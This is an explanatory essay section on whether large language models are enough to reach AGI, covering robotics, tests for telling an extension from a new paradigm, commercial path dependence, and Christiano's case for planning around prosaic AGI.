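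The mathematical proofs don't apply to physical skill, and Genewein and colleagues leave general robotics out of their forecasts. The AAAI panel wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. It argued that text leaves out everyday knowledge that people take for granted, and that watching video does not teach a machine how to act. But it saw no intrinsic obstacle to building such robots and thought researchers might already have some or most of the building blocks.

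Language models may be one of those building blocks. In 2023, Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it to output a robot arm's movements as tokens. The robot could then follow some instructions that its robot training had not covered, such as picking up an object that could serve as an improvised hammer. This is some evidence that language models could be part of the method even in robotics. Whether poor physical skill counts against their being enough on their own depends on the definition of AGI, since most of the human-relative definitions leave out physical tasks.

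### When an extension becomes a new method

Whether LLMs are sufficient also depends on what "LLMs with further training" includes. GPT-3 did little besides predict text. A leading system of 2026 is also trained with reinforcement learning, uses tools, keeps notes and may work in a team of agents. Pachocki sees most of these techniques as ways to use what a model learned through prediction. Kaplan puts more weight on reinforcement learning.

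The history of OpenAI's models partly supports each of them. Mowshowitz infers from the company's figures that its progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pretraining. Lorica attributes much of the capability gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up when companies began using more reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and computation per answer. One of its four measures, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again. The main source of progress changed twice in about three years, but people kept calling the systems LLMs.

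Data are part of the method too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training techniques reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about 1/30,000 of the computation used to train GPT-3, so the balance may differ in leading models. If it is similar, someone who looks only at the architecture will underestimate how much the method has changed.

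One way to tell an extension from a new paradigm is to remove the old core and see what still works. A turbocharger is useless without a piston engine, so it is an extension of that engine, whereas an electric car is a new paradigm because it runs without one. For LLMs, the equivalent test is to remove the network trained on human text.

A paradigm also includes shared standards of success, so a change in how developers judge their work is another sign of a new paradigm. The table applies both tests to changes researchers have made or proposed. The verdicts are judgments based on how each change works.

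| Change | What happens without the text-trained network | How developers judge success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | The system has almost nothing to build on | Correct answers to checkable problems | Extension |
| Tools, notes and teams of agents | Nothing is left that can use them | Mostly the same tests as before | Extension |
| Continual learning on the job | The system fails at first, but might depend less on the network over time | Improvement over months of work | Unclear |
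| LeCun's world model | It still works, because it learns from video and action | Whether its plans succeed | New paradigm |
| Learning from experience alone | It still works, because it never had such a network | Reward from the environment | New paradigm |

The removal test shows only what a system currently depends on. AlphaGo learned from human games before it beat a champion in 2016, and anyone who had removed that stage would have concluded that it was essential. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion. A network trained on text might likewise turn out to be a temporary aid.

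A third test is whether scaling curves from smaller systems predict the performance of a new system of the same design. If they do, developers are probably still extending a paradigm. But a sudden improvement doesn't necessarily mean a new paradigm, as the dispute over OpenAI's loss curve shows.

Researchers would need to agree on such tests in advance. OpenAI counts Astra as a success for its methods, while Marcus thinks the model's use of symbols vindicates his criticism of them. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If one of those algorithms replaced the transformer but still trained the system to predict data, Pachocki could say that LLMs had succeeded, while Marcus could argue that they had needed replacing.

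### Commercial reasons to stay with LLMs

Companies might keep building LLMs even if LLMs are not enough to reach AGI. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan try not to assume that today's systems were inevitable. They regard these systems as products of particular decisions about interfaces, training, business models and infrastructure, which make some futures easier to reach and others harder. They look for "leverage nodes", points where a small change had large effects later, and for dead ends that show what else companies might have built.

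Economists call this path dependence, because early choices affect the value of later ones. Suppose a company has bought chips that suit LLMs, hired people who can train such models and sold subscriptions to a chatbot. A new design would have to be much better than an LLM to be worth the switch, even if a company starting from nothing would choose it. Rivals in the same position face the same choice, and graduates who want jobs learn the skills these companies need. The hardware lottery is an example involving chips, but customers and staff can have the same effect.

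Fletcher and Khan think company definitions of AGI are part of this process. A definition draws attention to some abilities, helps justify the company's business model and affects what others measure. For instance, OpenAI's charter emphasizes economically valuable work, and OpenAI sells a product that does such work. Fletcher and Khan would also ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence on a large scale, rather than which model is smartest.

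Path dependence is a good reason not to treat the dominance of LLMs as evidence that they are enough to reach AGI, but it doesn't show that they are a poor choice. Companies also invested in LLMs because they kept improving, and path dependence alone can't account for results such as a proof about fluid flow. It probably explains the low spending on alternatives better than it explains why LLMs work. It also makes the lack of a successful rival weaker evidence against other designs, because most of them have never had comparable resources.

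### Prosaic AGI as a planning assumption

Some people have to act before anyone knows whether LLMs are enough to build AGI. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI do what people intend, proposed a way to plan for this uncertainty in his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that developers build without discovering anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence, perhaps just by training much larger neural networks with existing methods.

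Christiano argued that safety researchers should give priority to the case in which AGI is built with existing methods. He did not claim that this would happen, but he thought it was possible and would leave the least time to prepare. Building such a system might also teach its makers little about how to control it. Researchers could study existing methods right away, whereas work on an unknown design would have to rely on guesses.

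Assuming that AGI will be prosaic, meaning built with current methods, can be reasonable even for someone who thinks it probably won't be. Suppose a researcher gives prosaic AGI a 20% chance. If a year of work on current methods is worth 5 units if they turn out to be sufficient and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 0.2 × 5 = 1. A year of work on unknown designs might be worth only 1 unit even if one of them is needed, because the researcher has to guess what it will look like. Its expected value is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the researcher should work on current methods.

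The same reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to build AGI. If every builder worked on the method that seemed most promising, nobody would find out whether a neglected one was better. But a safety researcher has good reason to concentrate on the systems that companies are building. For safety research, the fact that LLMs are the dominant method matters more than whether they are enough to reach AGI, so researchers who disagree about the latter can still agree on which systems to study.
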